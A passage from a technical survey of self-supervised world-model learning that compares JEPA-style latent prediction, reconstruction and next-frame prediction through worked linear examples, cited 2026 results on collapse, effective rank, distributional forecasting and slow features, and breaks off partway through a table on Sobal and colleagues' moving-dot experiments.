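All the explicit remedies require latent states to differ from one another, without restricting what information makes them differ. Xu (2026) proves in *Good Views Are Not Enough* that the best encoder can therefore keep noise.

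Xu's smallest example has two scenes, each of which can appear with either of two irrelevant details. An encoder that ignores the detail outputs only two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Another encoder outputs 0.1 or 1.3 for the first scene and −0.1 or −1.3 for the second, depending on the detail. Its forecasts are worse because the detail is completely unpredictable, but its four values fit the bell curve much better. Its total loss is about 0.369, whereas every encoder that ignores the detail has a loss above 0.417.

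A larger example has 513 scenes and 512 random binary details, redrawn for every view. An encoder that outputs only the details has a loss of 1.27, while any encoder that outputs only the scene has a loss of 2.18. The details-only encoder may not have the lowest possible loss, but Xu proves that every encoder that does keeps some of this noise.

Xu designed these worlds to produce the conflict, using scenes that can't form a Gaussian distribution by themselves. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* mentions a contrasting 2026 proof that prediction with a Gaussian constraint recovers the world's underlying variables up to a linear map. Xu notes that this proof applies to a world whose variables are themselves Gaussian.

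A variance or Gaussian regulariser is likely to conflict with LeCun's reason for predicting in latent space when the latent state has more entries than the filmed scene has predictable features. The regulariser penalises leaving the spare entries constant, and encoding the flicker in one of them lowers that penalty.

### When does a feature grow?

Systems like I-JEPA often avoid collapse even though their objective does not rule it out. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain this for a JEPA with a linear encoder and predictor. They start the encoder close to zero and work out which features grow.

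Under some simplifying assumptions, the encoder splits into independent modes, each linking one pattern in the input to one direction in the latent state. Let $w$ be the strength of a mode in the encoder and $\bar w$ its strength in the slow copy. With dots for rates of change, training follows:

$$\dot w=-\sigma w+\gamma\bar w,\qquad \dot{\bar w}=\beta(w-\bar w)$$

The decay $\sigma$ comes from the penalty on the size of the prediction, the drive $\gamma$ from the prediction's agreement with the target, and $\beta$ is the speed at which the copy follows. Trying a solution proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$ gives:

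$$\lambda^2+(\beta+\sigma)\lambda+\beta\sigma(1-\mu)=0,\qquad \mu=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

If $\mu$ is above 1, the last term is negative, so one solution for $\lambda$ is positive and the mode grows. If $\mu$ is below 1, the mode shrinks to zero. The copy's speed affects only how fast the mode grows or shrinks, as the rates for $\sigma=1$ show.

| Ratio $\mu$ | Slow copy, $\beta=0.1$ | Fast copy, $\beta=1$ |
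|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | grows at 0.044 | grows at 0.225 |
| 0.5 | shrinks at 0.048 | shrinks at 0.293 |

De Melo Costa and colleagues' model hides part of the input instead of forecasting a later frame, but the same equations apply to the filmed scene. Suppose the predictor initially multiplies the latent state by $\alpha$. A feature with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$ between frames has a drive of $\alpha\rho v$ and a decay of $\alpha^2v$, so their ratio is $\mu=\rho/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.7$, the ratio is 1.43 for the watermark, 1.29 for the ball, 0.86 for the tree and 0 for the screen. The watermark and the ball grow, while the other two disappear. Variance cancels out of the ratio and affects only how fast a feature grows or disappears.

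The number of growing modes also limits the encoder's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. If two features are above the threshold, the growing part of the encoder has rank two at most, even if the latent state has hundreds of entries. The predictor trains at the same time but barely changes while the encoder is close to zero.

In this model, SIGReg lowers the threshold from 1 to $1-d/\alpha^2$, where $d$ is the strength of its effect, and a small VICReg penalty acts similarly. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $d=0.1$, the threshold is about 0.80 and the tree grows too. With $d$ above 0.49, the threshold is negative and even the flicker grows, which fits Xu's result.

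De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the theory on more than 800 configurations of a small JEPA for tabular data, varying the predictor's initial scale and the amount of masking. They compared the predicted limit on rank with the effective rank after training, which is roughly the number of directions the latent states actually use. The correlation was 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third, where several leading modes were nearly tied. Accuracy fell when the predictor's initial scale was too large, as the formula implies.

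They also designed a predictor that starts close to the identity, so it initially leaves its input almost unchanged. In a short ImageNet test, this predictor raised I-JEPA's linear-probe accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%. Adding SIGReg instead raised it to 29.2%, and adding both raised it to 32.2%. This result supports the theory less strongly than the tabular tests do, because the proof covers only linear models near the start of training. When they froze the new predictor in its initial state, the representation collapsed and the whole gain disappeared.

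The final loss was a poor guide to quality. In one group of tabular runs, the standard predictor reached a loss of 0.000 and an accuracy of 28.2%, while the new predictor finished with a loss of 0.457 and an accuracy of 43.3%.

### What effective rank measures

Since the loss can't reveal a collapse, researchers often monitor effective rank. Collect the latent states of many observations in a matrix, let $s_i$ be its singular values, which measure how strongly the states extend in each direction, and divide each by their sum to get $p_i$. The effective rank is:

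$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and a single nonzero one gives 1. If one of two singular values is a tenth of the other, the effective rank is 1.36, even though the representation may have lost no information.

A low effective rank is a good warning of collapse, but a high one doesn't show which features the state contains. Eight entries of independent noise have an effective rank of about 8, while a single entry that records the ball perfectly has an effective rank of 1.

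Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, shows that this matters in real training runs. Kakati trained LeJEPA encoders on artificial images generated from three known numbers, and measured at each stage of training how well linear probes could recover those numbers. In nine of ten runs, the probes' average $R^2$ rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak, even though the loss kept falling and the effective rank rose. When the saved encoder was chosen by lowest loss or highest effective rank, its $R^2$ was a median of 0.21 below that of the best one available.

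Both views of each image shared all three numbers, so the encoder did not need to discard them to reduce the prediction loss. Nonlinear probes showed the same decline, though the information may still have been present in a form that none of the probes could read. The encoders were small and trained with a simplified recipe, and the decline appeared in only three of ten runs at the recommended SIGReg weight. Masked autoencoders trained on the same images showed no decline.

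Effective rank is also unreliable for comparing different methods. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026), models with higher effective rank did not always have higher accuracy in detecting disease. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) points out that RankMe, a well-known version of the measure, was meant for comparing settings of a single method.

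### Forecasting the mean or the distribution

Even without collapse, squared error trains the predictor to output only the mean of the next latent state. If one entry is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and both are equally likely, the best prediction is 0, which matches neither setting. The full form of Ni and colleagues' latent-prediction condition applies to the whole distribution of the next latent state, not just its mean.

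The difference also affects what the encoder has to keep. Suppose a ball's next position has the same mean on a dry floor and a wet one, but a standard deviation of 1 on the dry floor and 3 on the wet one, and both floors are equally common. The best prediction has an average squared error of 5 whether or not the state records the floor. If the predictor instead outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, recording the floor lowers its loss by about 0.26 nats per step, so training favors an encoder that records it.

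Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, builds a JEPA of this kind (the V stands for "variational", not "video"). Both the predictor and the target encoder output distributions, and for a forecast of the next time step the loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1})}\big[-\log p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1})\,\Vert\,p(z_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\beta$ weights the second term. If the target encoder outputs single points and the predictor's variance is fixed, minimising this loss is the same as minimising squared error.

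Huang proves that a constant encoder is never optimal for this loss, but the proof assumes that the target encoder still gives different outputs for different observations. It therefore leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the encoder and might collapse too. The KL term does not prevent this, because it is zero when the target encoder outputs $p(z)$ for every frame, which is the same posterior collapse that occurs in variational autoencoders.

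Forecasting a distribution does not always give a better latent state than forecasting only the mean. Huang mixed a four-number signal with distracting variation and fitted linear probes to recover the signal from the models' forecasts. At the highest noise level, the ordinary JEPA had an $R^2$ of 0.93 and VJEPA, which forecasts a distribution, had 0.87. Without the distractor, VJEPA had 0.999 and the ordinary JEPA 0.93. The noise in this system had a constant spread, so the mean contained almost everything worth forecasting.

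The mean is sometimes enough for planning too. Huang proves this for one step when the forecast is a Gaussian whose spread does not depend on the action and the planner minimizes a quadratic function of the next latent state. An obstacle breaks these conditions. If a robot may pass it on either side, the average of the two paths can go through it, and a collision may be possible even when the average path is clear.

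*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tests this with a predictor that outputs a mixture of bell curves, one for each possible future. In a simulated navigation task, a planner collided 55.6% of the time when it used only the mean of the forecast, and 0.25% of the time when it used the full mixture from the same trained model. A model with a single wide bell curve also avoided collisions, but its paths were about 25% longer because it treated the space between the two routes as likely. In a simpler test, the mixture had no advantage when the possible futures were close together.

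A mixture also has to stay consistent over time. In a video test, when the model chose a branch separately at each step, 99.6% of its predicted trajectories switched between incompatible futures. Choosing one branch for the whole trajectory eliminated the switching. The encoder was fixed, so the improvement came entirely from the predictor.

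## Which features survive when the latent state is small

A latent state with more entries than the world has features can hold all of them, whatever the objective. When it has fewer, the objective determines which features it leaves out. We can work out exactly which ones for the scene with the ball, the screen, the tree and the watermark if we assume that the features are independent, their statistics don't change over time, and each brightens its own pattern of pixels. We also assume that the encoder gets only the current frame, and that the encoder, decoder and predictor are all linear.

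### A score for each feature

A feature's score is how much the loss falls when the latent state includes that feature. For reconstruction, the score is the feature's variance $v$, by the principal-component argument.

For next-frame prediction, let the latent state hold the current value $f_t$ of one feature. If $\rho$ is the feature's correlation from one frame to the next, the best linear forecast of $f_{t+1}$ is $\rho f_t$, with an expected squared error of:

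$$\mathbb{E}(f_{t+1}-\rho f_t)^2=v-2\rho^2v+\rho^2v=v(1-\rho^2)$$

The state contains nothing about the other features, so each of them adds its full variance to the error. The total is the variance of the whole picture minus $v\rho^2$, which makes $v\rho^2$ the score. Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019) derive this in *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery*, a study of methods for finding the slow motions of molecules. They also check whether a mixture of two features could do better than either one. If the state holds $b_1f_1+b_2f_2$, the loss falls by:

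$$\frac{b_1^2v_1\,(v_1\rho_1^2)+b_2^2v_2\,(v_2\rho_2^2)}{b_1^2v_1+b_2^2v_2}$$

This is a weighted average of the two scores, so it cannot exceed the larger one. An equal mixture of tree and ball lowers the loss by 1.01, while the tree alone lowers it by 1.08.

Latent-space prediction needs a constraint against collapse. Suppose the constraint is that every entry of the latent state has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. An entry that holds one feature is then $f_t/\sqrt{v}$, and the best forecast of its next value has an error of $1-\rho^2$. The feature's variance $v$ cancels, so its score is $\rho^2$. Ranking features by $\rho^2$ also ranks them by the information they share with the next frame.

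The correlation is squared because of the predictor. A light that tends to alternate between bright and dim, with a correlation of −0.9, scores as high as the ball because the predictor can learn to flip the sign. Without a predictor, the loss is the distance between successive states. *SplitJEPA* (2026) notes that, for states with this normalisation, minimising that distance maximises their agreement. The alternating light would have a loss of 3.8, worse than the screen's 2.

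| | Reconstruction, $v$ | Next-frame prediction, $v\rho^2$ | Latent prediction, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flickering screen | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaying tree | 3 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Watermark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Kept with one number | screen | tree | watermark |
| Kept with two | screen, tree | tree, ball | watermark, ball |
| Kept with three | screen, tree, ball | tree, ball, watermark | watermark, ball, tree |

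If the state holds a single number, none of the objectives keeps the ball. With two numbers, both predictive objectives keep the ball but reconstruction does not. The other feature they keep differs, because next-frame prediction gives almost no weight to the faint watermark, while latent prediction, which favours slow features, ranks it first.

The predictive objectives differ again when the latent state has a fourth number. Storing the screen does not improve next-frame prediction, so the fourth number can stay unused. Latent prediction with the variance constraint has to use it, and the screen is the only thing left to store. This is the linear version of Xu's finding that constraints against collapse can make an encoder keep noise.

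### The units of the error

The scores for the two predictive objectives differ only by the factor $v$, which can be removed by rescaling the observations. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that gives every feature variance 1 and makes the features uncorrelated. After whitening, next-frame prediction also ranks features by $\rho^2$, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend whitening when the model is linear. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) similarly describes whitening as removing the influence of the past's and the future's own variances, leaving only the link between past and future.

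In a linear model, next-frame prediction favours large features because the loss measures error in raw pixels, not because of the decoder. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) reaches a similar result for a model that infers actions from video. With whitened data, the model's reconstruction-style objective is equivalent to canonical correlation analysis, a classical method that finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables.

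Whitening gives all four features a reconstruction score of 1, so a small autoencoder would be no more likely to keep the ball than the screen. Whitening therefore does not turn reconstruction into a predictive objective.

The rules extend to features that overlap in the picture or depend on one another. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels in one frame, and $C_1$ the covariance matrix between the next frame and the current one. Each objective keeps the leading directions of a different matrix. For the two predictive objectives, these are directions in the whitened picture.

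| Objective | Matrix | Value for an independent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $C$ | $v$ |
| Next-frame prediction | $C_1C^{-1/2}$ | $\rho\sqrt{v}$ |
| Latent prediction | $C^{-1/2}C_1C^{-1/2}$ | $\rho$ |

Squaring the last two values gives the scores above. The last row also assumes that the recording has the same statistics when played backwards. This matters because a JEPA applies one encoder to both frames, whereas canonical correlation analysis can use a different one for each.

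### Forecasting further ahead

The ranking can also depend on which frame is predicted. If only a feature's latest value helps to forecast it, its correlation over $k$ frames is $\rho^k$, and its score for predicting the frame $k$ steps ahead is $v\rho^{2k}$. One frame ahead, the tree scores 1.08 and the ball 0.81. Two frames ahead, the tree scores 0.39 and the ball 0.66, so a one-number state would keep the ball instead. From 22 frames ahead, even the watermark scores higher than the ball. Latent prediction ranks the features the same way at every distance, because raising all the correlations to the same power does not change their order.

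### When the encoder is nonlinear

Rescaling stops being a reliable remedy when the encoder is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues simulated a particle in a landscape with two circular valleys, one inside the other, separated by a barrier. The particle moves around a valley on a timescale of about 4,700 steps but crosses the barrier on a timescale of about 105,000, so the valley it is in is much more predictable than its angle. They then trained a network with a one-number latent state on whitened coordinates to forecast the particle's position 3,000 steps later.

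The network's latent state mostly recorded the angle. By symmetry, the average position in either valley is the centre of the circles, so knowing the valley does not reduce the squared error, which stays at 2. Chen and colleagues estimated that knowing the angle would reduce it to 1.44, and the trained network reached 1.48. No rescaling of the coordinates can change this. A similar network trained to maximise the correlation of its latent state over time recorded the valley instead.

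This is good evidence that measuring success in latent space can preserve a predictable feature that squared error in observation space misses. But the miss is partly due to the use of squared error. The valley changes the distribution of later positions but not their average, so recording it would help a model that forecast the whole distribution.

### Augmented images in place of successive frames

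Systems that learn from still images show the same split between the two kinds of score. They often train on pairs of augmented views, which are copies of one picture altered by cropping, masking or adding noise. Van Assel and colleagues solve two linear objectives of this kind exactly. One reconstructs the original picture from an altered view. The other, joint embedding, gives two views similar latent states while keeping the entries of the state uncorrelated and equally large.

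If the alteration adds noise of variance $\theta$ to a feature of variance $v$, their solutions rank independent features by:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+\theta}\qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+\theta}$$

The fraction $v/(v+\theta)$ measures how well a feature survives the alteration, much as $\rho^2$ measures how well it persists over time. Reconstruction multiplies this fraction by the feature's variance, but joint embedding does not.

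This explains why the better method depends on how strong the irrelevant features are. Suppose the ball is the only useful feature and the alteration adds noise of variance 1 to it. Its score is then 0.5 under both objectives. An irrelevant feature that the alteration leaves untouched may score higher, but adding noise to it lowers its score, as with the denoising autoencoder. The table shows how much noise each objective needs.

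| Variance of the irrelevant feature | Added noise needed, reconstruction | Added noise needed, joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | more than 0.25 |
| 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| 4 | more than 28 | more than 4 |

Van Assel and colleagues call this matching the augmentation to the noise, and they prove when each objective needs less of it. With one useful feature, joint embedding needs less matching than reconstruction when the irrelevant features are stronger than that feature's variance, and more when they are weaker. They therefore advise choosing between the two by the strength of the irrelevant features, and they think the choice will usually be joint embedding because real photographs contain strong backgrounds.

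Both methods need tailored augmentation however much data they have, because a self-supervised model learns what to ignore only from the augmentation. A model trained on labels can manage without tailoring, given enough examples, because it sees the same label with many different backgrounds and can learn that the background does not matter.

Their experiments with deep networks trained each model on pictures from 100 categories, with each picture corrupted the same way every time it appeared. Relative to training on clean pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for the masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO, and 12.4% for BYOL, which trains an encoder to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for another view of the same picture. With pixelation, for example, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% for the masked autoencoder and from 68.7% to 60.2% for DINO.

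The masked autoencoder is easier to compare with DINO than with BYOL, because it used the same type of network as DINO but not BYOL. Even so, each method had its own standard augmentations, so the objective was not the only difference. Pixelation and blur also destroy useful detail, whereas in the theory irrelevant features are only added alongside the useful ones.

These results do not transfer directly to video, because the views are augmentations rather than time steps. Two crops of one frame can both contain the same flicker from the flickering screen, so joint embedding may treat the screen as a perfectly stable feature, whereas latent prediction drops the flicker because it is unrelated from one frame to the next. In video, changes in the scene take the place of the added noise, and the designer controls them only indirectly, for instance by choosing how many frames ahead to predict.

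### Which features grow first

The scores describe the best possible encoder, but training may stop before reaching it. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) work out the order in which a linear encoder with $L$ layers learns features. They compare a JEPA, which treats its target as fixed during each update, with a model that predicts the target in observation space. They call the second model a masked autoencoder, but their video version predicts the next frame.

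Two properties of a feature matter here. One is the covariance $\lambda$ between its value in the input and its value in the target. The other is the regression coefficient $b$, which is $\lambda$ divided by the feature's variance in the input and gives the slope of the best linear forecast. For our scene, $\lambda=\rho v$ and $b=\rho$. If $w$ is the feature's strength in the encoder and the dot means its rate of change, training follows:

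$$\begin{aligned}
\text{JEPA:}\quad \dot w&=\lambda w^{3-1/L}-\tfrac{\lambda}{b}w^3\\
\text{next frame:}\quad \dot w&=\lambda w^{2-1/L}-\tfrac{\lambda}{b}w^3
\end{aligned}$$

Setting the rates to zero gives final strengths of $b^L$ for the JEPA and $b^{L/(L+1)}$ for next-frame prediction. The difference is large in a deep encoder. With five layers, for example, the strengths are $b^5$ and $b^{5/6}$.

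| Feature | Covariance $\lambda$ | Coefficient $b$ | Final strength, JEPA | Final strength, next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Swaying tree | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Watermark | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The screen has no covariance with the next frame and never grows. The JEPA almost removes the tree as well, even though the model has room for every feature. With many more layers, only the feature with the highest coefficient would remain strong.

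When all strengths start close to zero, the time a feature takes to grow is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$ under both objectives, so features with high covariance grow first. In a JEPA, the time also depends on the regression coefficient, and this effect increases with depth. For two features with the same covariance and a starting strength of 0.001, Littwin and colleagues' formula implies that one with a coefficient of 0.6 takes about 3% longer to grow than one with a coefficient of 0.9 in a two-layer JEPA, and 32% longer in a five-layer one. For next-frame prediction, the coefficient hardly affects the time.

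That can be enough to reverse the order. In one of their simulations, the features with higher covariance had lower coefficients. The observation-space model learned the high-covariance features first, and the JEPA learned the high-coefficient ones first. The effect is weaker in our scene, where a five-layer JEPA starting from 0.001 still learns the tree before the ball, but the ball takes about 1.5 times as long instead of twice as long.

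Random noise on a feature lowers its coefficient without changing its covariance. If a poor camera adds independent noise of variance 1 to the ball, the covariance $\lambda$ stays at 0.9 while the coefficient $b$ falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A deep JEPA then learns the ball more slowly and gives it much less weight. Littwin and colleagues suggest that this is why JEPAs tend to learn low-noise features, and that it may also make them vulnerable to slow or spurious features.

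The watermark scores highest under latent prediction, but its covariance is so small that it takes more than 100 times as long to grow as the tree does. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end with the ball and the tree in the latent state and hardly any trace of the watermark, so final scores alone are not a reliable guide to which features survive. A JEPA with an explicit variance penalty may behave differently, because the penalty directly pushes weak entries to grow.

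The theory assumes independent features and special starting weights, although simulations with ordinary random starting weights gave the same pattern. Littwin and colleagues have not tested it on practical, nonlinear systems, so it is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of why JEPAs avoid noise.

### Was reconstruction to blame?

Huang tested the contrast between variance and predictability with a four-number signal and a four-number distractor. Every model had a four-number latent state, which could hold the signal or the distractor but not both. When the distractor was strongest, a linear probe recovered the signal on new data with these scores. Huang used a second probe to check for the distractor.

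| Model | $R^2$ for the signal | $R^2$ for the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Next-observation prediction | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| JEPA | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The order matches the three scores. The autoencoder's score depends only on variance, which is larger for the distractor than for the signal. The distractor is also slightly less predictable, which favors the signal a little under next-observation prediction and a lot under the JEPA.

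Huang concludes that a model of this type will ignore noise regardless of its magnitude. The magnitude does not affect the score, but the distractor is not really noise, since its correlation from one step to the next is 0.9. The JEPA drops it because the signal is even more predictable. If the distractor had been more predictable than the signal, the JEPA would have kept it and dropped the signal.

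Potapov and colleagues examined a very similar system, in which training the autoencoder to predict the next observation closed only part of the gap to the JEPA. This may be because the error is still measured in observation space, so the distractor contributes to it in proportion to its variance.

An encoder with random weights beat the autoencoder both with and without the forecast, so training on reconstruction had made the latent state worse than no training. A random encoder mixes the signal with the distractor, so a probe can recover some of each, whereas a trained autoencoder with only four entries in its latent state fills them with the distractor. Training the encoder and predictor in turn, without a reconstruction loss, brought the score close to the JEPA's, though results varied a lot between runs.

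The principal component results weaken the earlier evidence against reconstruction. With a strong distractor, the first four components scored about as badly as the autoencoder, but components five to eight recovered the signal better than the JEPA did and were more stable as the noise grew. Linear reconstruction had separated the signal from the distractor very well, but the four-number state was too small to include the signal.

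Using components five to eight requires knowing that the signal is there. With a weak distractor the signal is in the first four components, and with a distractor of intermediate strength it is spread across both groups. Potapov and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder that learns which entries to use. Its latent state has more than four entries, all of which help to reconstruct the observation. A trainable gate passes four of them to a predictor, and the loss is the sum of the prediction and reconstruction errors. Each entry is a projection of the observation onto a unit vector, so the encoder cannot reduce the prediction error by shrinking the entries.

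This gated predictive autoencoder matched or beat the JEPA in the paper's tests. The result shows that a model can both reconstruct its input and select predictable features, provided its state is large enough to reconstruct everything and only part of that state has to be predictable.

The gate had trouble when there was no distractor. Potapov and colleagues explain that an absent distractor is very easy to predict, and the arithmetic supports this. With directions of length 1, an entry keeps its feature's variance, so its prediction error is $v(1-\rho^2)$. In our scene this gives a sensible order, with 0 for the watermark, 0.19 for the ball, 1.92 for the tree and 4 for the screen. But an unpredictable feature with a variance of 0.1 would have an error of only 0.1, lower than the ball's. A gate that minimises this error therefore favours weak features as well as predictable ones. Some of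 its success with a strong distractor may come from the distractor's size, so it would be worth testing the gate on a weak but unpredictable one.

The study uses only a small linear system, and nobody yet knows whether the gated design works on video. The study's methodological advice applies more widely. Potapov and colleagues recommend varying the size of the latent state and the way of testing it, and including simple baselines such as principal components, before blaming an objective for a bad result. In our scene, size alone can change how the three objectives compare. When an experimenter probes for the ball, all three fail with a one-number state, only reconstruction fails with a two-number state, and all three succeed with a three-number state.

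## Temporal coherence and the pull towards slow features

The watermark scored highest under latent prediction because it never changes within a recording. Features that stay constant are easy to predict, whether or not they matter. JEPAs trained on video sometimes fill their latent state with information about a fixed background and lose the objects that move in front of it.

### Coherence, slowness and sufficiency

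Quellec measures temporal coherence by the error of a learned transition $f$ from one latent state to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(z_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The temporal coherence loss is the latent prediction loss without the action. Scaling down the state also reduces the error, so a fair comparison between encoders has to divide the error by the state's variance.

Slowness is stricter than coherence. A slow state hardly changes from one step to the next, so the transition can leave it unchanged. The sweeping second hand of a clock is coherent but not slow. Predictive sufficiency concerns future observations, and a state's future values can be perfectly predictable from its current one even if it contains almost no information about those observations. The ball on the ring of eight positions, with its random display, shows how the three properties differ.

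| What the state holds | Slow | Coherent | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | yes | yes | no |
| Direction | yes | yes | no |
| Position | no | no | no |
| Position and direction | no | yes | yes |
| Last two frames, copied perfectly | no | no | yes |

The direction, like the watermark, is fixed within a recording. The copy of two frames is sufficient but cannot be predicted, because five of its fourteen bits are new and random at every step.

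A sufficient state can also be hard to forecast even if it contains no noise. Suppose we number the sixteen combinations of position and direction in random order and use that number as the state. A lookup table would forecast the next number exactly, but a linear transition would usually do little better than guessing the average. Coherence therefore depends on which transitions we allow, and encoding the same information differently can change it without affecting sufficiency.

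### Training on coherence alone

Quellec's benchmark simulates a point that bounces around a box. Its true state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The encoder receives twelve noisy measurements and produces a latent state with four entries. Some of the measurements depend on calibration settings that, much like the watermark, stay fixed within a trajectory and differ between trajectories. The table shows results for three objectives used alone and two combinations, averaged over five training runs.

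| Training objective | Error in forecasting observations five steps ahead | Reconstruction error | One-step latent error | Linear $R^2$ for position and velocity | Accuracy in guessing the calibration type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation prediction | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.255 | 0.63 | 99% |
| Reconstruction | 0.643 | 0.013 | 0.231 | 0.69 | 99% |
| Coherence | 0.427 | 0.426 | 0.000008 | 0.09 | 51% |
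| Coherence, variance and invariance | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.0008 | 0.79 | 28% |
| The same with weak observation prediction | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.0013 | 0.85 | 27% |

Coherence alone gave a state that was almost perfectly predictable, but position and velocity could barely be read from it. The state kept some information about the calibration, which a classifier identified correctly 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The first combination, which adds a VICReg-style penalty and a penalty on calibration information, raised the $R^2$ to 0.79 but needs labels for the calibration type.

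Some of these errors come from untrained parts of the model. The two objectives with no loss on observations do not train the decoder, so their errors of about 0.43 are weak evidence about the state. Reconstruction alone does not train the transition.

Observation prediction also kept the calibration, because the calibration affects the measurements being forecast. Quellec calculates that forecasts from a state without calibration information cannot have an error below about 0.089, so the 0.093 in the last row is close to that limit. When Quellec removed the affected measurements from the training targets, the classifier's accuracy fell to 26% without any invariance penalty. The benchmark is easy in one respect, since a single observation reveals most of the true state.

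### Slow feature analysis

Researchers once sought slow features deliberately. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced a method that finds functions $y_j=g_j(x)$ of the input whose outputs vary as slowly as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot y_j^2\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle y_j\rangle=0,\quad \langle y_j^2\rangle=1,\quad \langle y_i y_j\rangle=0 \text{ for } i<j$$

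The dot means rate of change and the angle brackets mean an average over time. As Wiskott (2003) explains, the first two constraints rule out a constant output, and the third stops later outputs from repeating earlier ones. Each output depends only on the current input, so the method cannot make an output slow by averaging inputs over time.

For successive frames, the quantity to minimise becomes $2(1-\rho)$. This is 0 for the watermark, 0.2 for the ball, 0.8 for the tree and 2 for the screen, so the four rank in the same order as under latent prediction.

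The method first expands the input into many nonlinear functions, such as all products of two measurements. It then whitens the result, applies principal component analysis to its rate of change, and keeps the directions that change least. This directly finds the best solution within the chosen family of functions and orders the features by slowness.

The expansion matters because a slow quantity may be hidden in fast measurements. Suppose two sensors read $a\cos\varphi$ and $a\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ turns quickly and $a$ drifts slowly. No weighted sum of the readings is slow, but the sum of their squares is $a^2$, which changes slowly.

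The same reasoning explains why slowness seemed a good way to find objects and causes. When a bird flies across a video, each pixel on its path changes within a few frames, while the bird's identity stays the same and its position changes gradually. Slow features should therefore describe the bird rather than the pixels. Wiskott and Sejnowski trained a hierarchical network on one-dimensional objects, and it learned to ignore changes in position, size, rotation or contrast, depending on the training data. It generalised to new objects after training on only a few, but did worse when it had to learn several of these invariances at once.

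A recent theorem partly justifies this hope. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that if a world's variables are independent, Gaussian and equally persistent, and the latent state has as many entries as there are variables, the encoder with the lowest LeJEPA loss recovers those variables up to a rotation. If a variable has correlation $\rho$ between frames, the quadratic part of a function of that variable has correlation $\rho^2$, the cubic part $\rho^3$, and so on, so any nonlinear distortion of the variable changes faster than the variable itself.

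The condition that the variables be equally persistent matters. Suppose one variable has a correlation of 0.99 and the ball 0.9. Since $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.904, ten uncorrelated functions of the first variable are all slower than the ball, and under the constraints of slow feature analysis they could fill a ten-entry state. A linear encoder could use only one entry for that variable. SIGReg would penalise a state filled with these functions because its entries are not jointly Gaussian, but an encoder can instead use the thousands of independent pixel values in a textured background.

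### The moving dot

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed this pull towards slow features in very simple videos. In each video, a single dot moves around a square for 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the model receives each move as input. The background is either random noise or a photograph. It either changes every frame or stays fixed within a video and differs between videos.

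Sobal and colleagues trained two JEPAs on a million videos, one with VICReg and one with a contrastive loss called SimCLR. The encoder turns the first frame into a 512-entry state, the predictor moves this state forward using the known actions, and a linear probe estimates the dot's position at every step. The comparison also includes inverse dynamics and a model that they call reconstruction. This model decodes the predicted states and is trained to match the later frames, so it does observation-space prediction.

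All the methods found the dot when there was no background or when the background changed every frame. With a fixed background, both JEPAs failed, even though Sobal and colleagues tuned them separately for each noise level. The decoder-based model worked with backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics worked throughout. However, the JEPAs handled changing noise without retuning, whereas the decoder-based model did much worse on changing random noise with untuned settings.

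In the theoretical explanation, the encoder copies 512 values of fixed Gaussian noise from the background, and the predictor returns its input unchanged.

- The prediction error is zero because the noise is the same in every frame.
- The variance penalty is zero if the noise varies enough between videos.
- The covariance penalty is zero, given enough videos, because the noise values are independent.

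No term of the VICReg loss can be negative, so no encoder can do better than this one, which contains nothing about the dot.

*H-JEPA* (2026) objects that this proves only that the bad solution reaches zero loss, not that training favors it, and gives stronger results of its own. The objection is fair because the predictor knows the actions, so it could also forecast the dot almost perfectly if the encoder recorded it. Copying the background may be easier to learn, since the predictor then has almost nothing to do.

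Another test used three dots in separate colour channels. One followed the known actions, one moved unpredictably and one stayed still. A useful state would record the first and third. The table gives the typical error in each dot's position as a fraction of the square's side length.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
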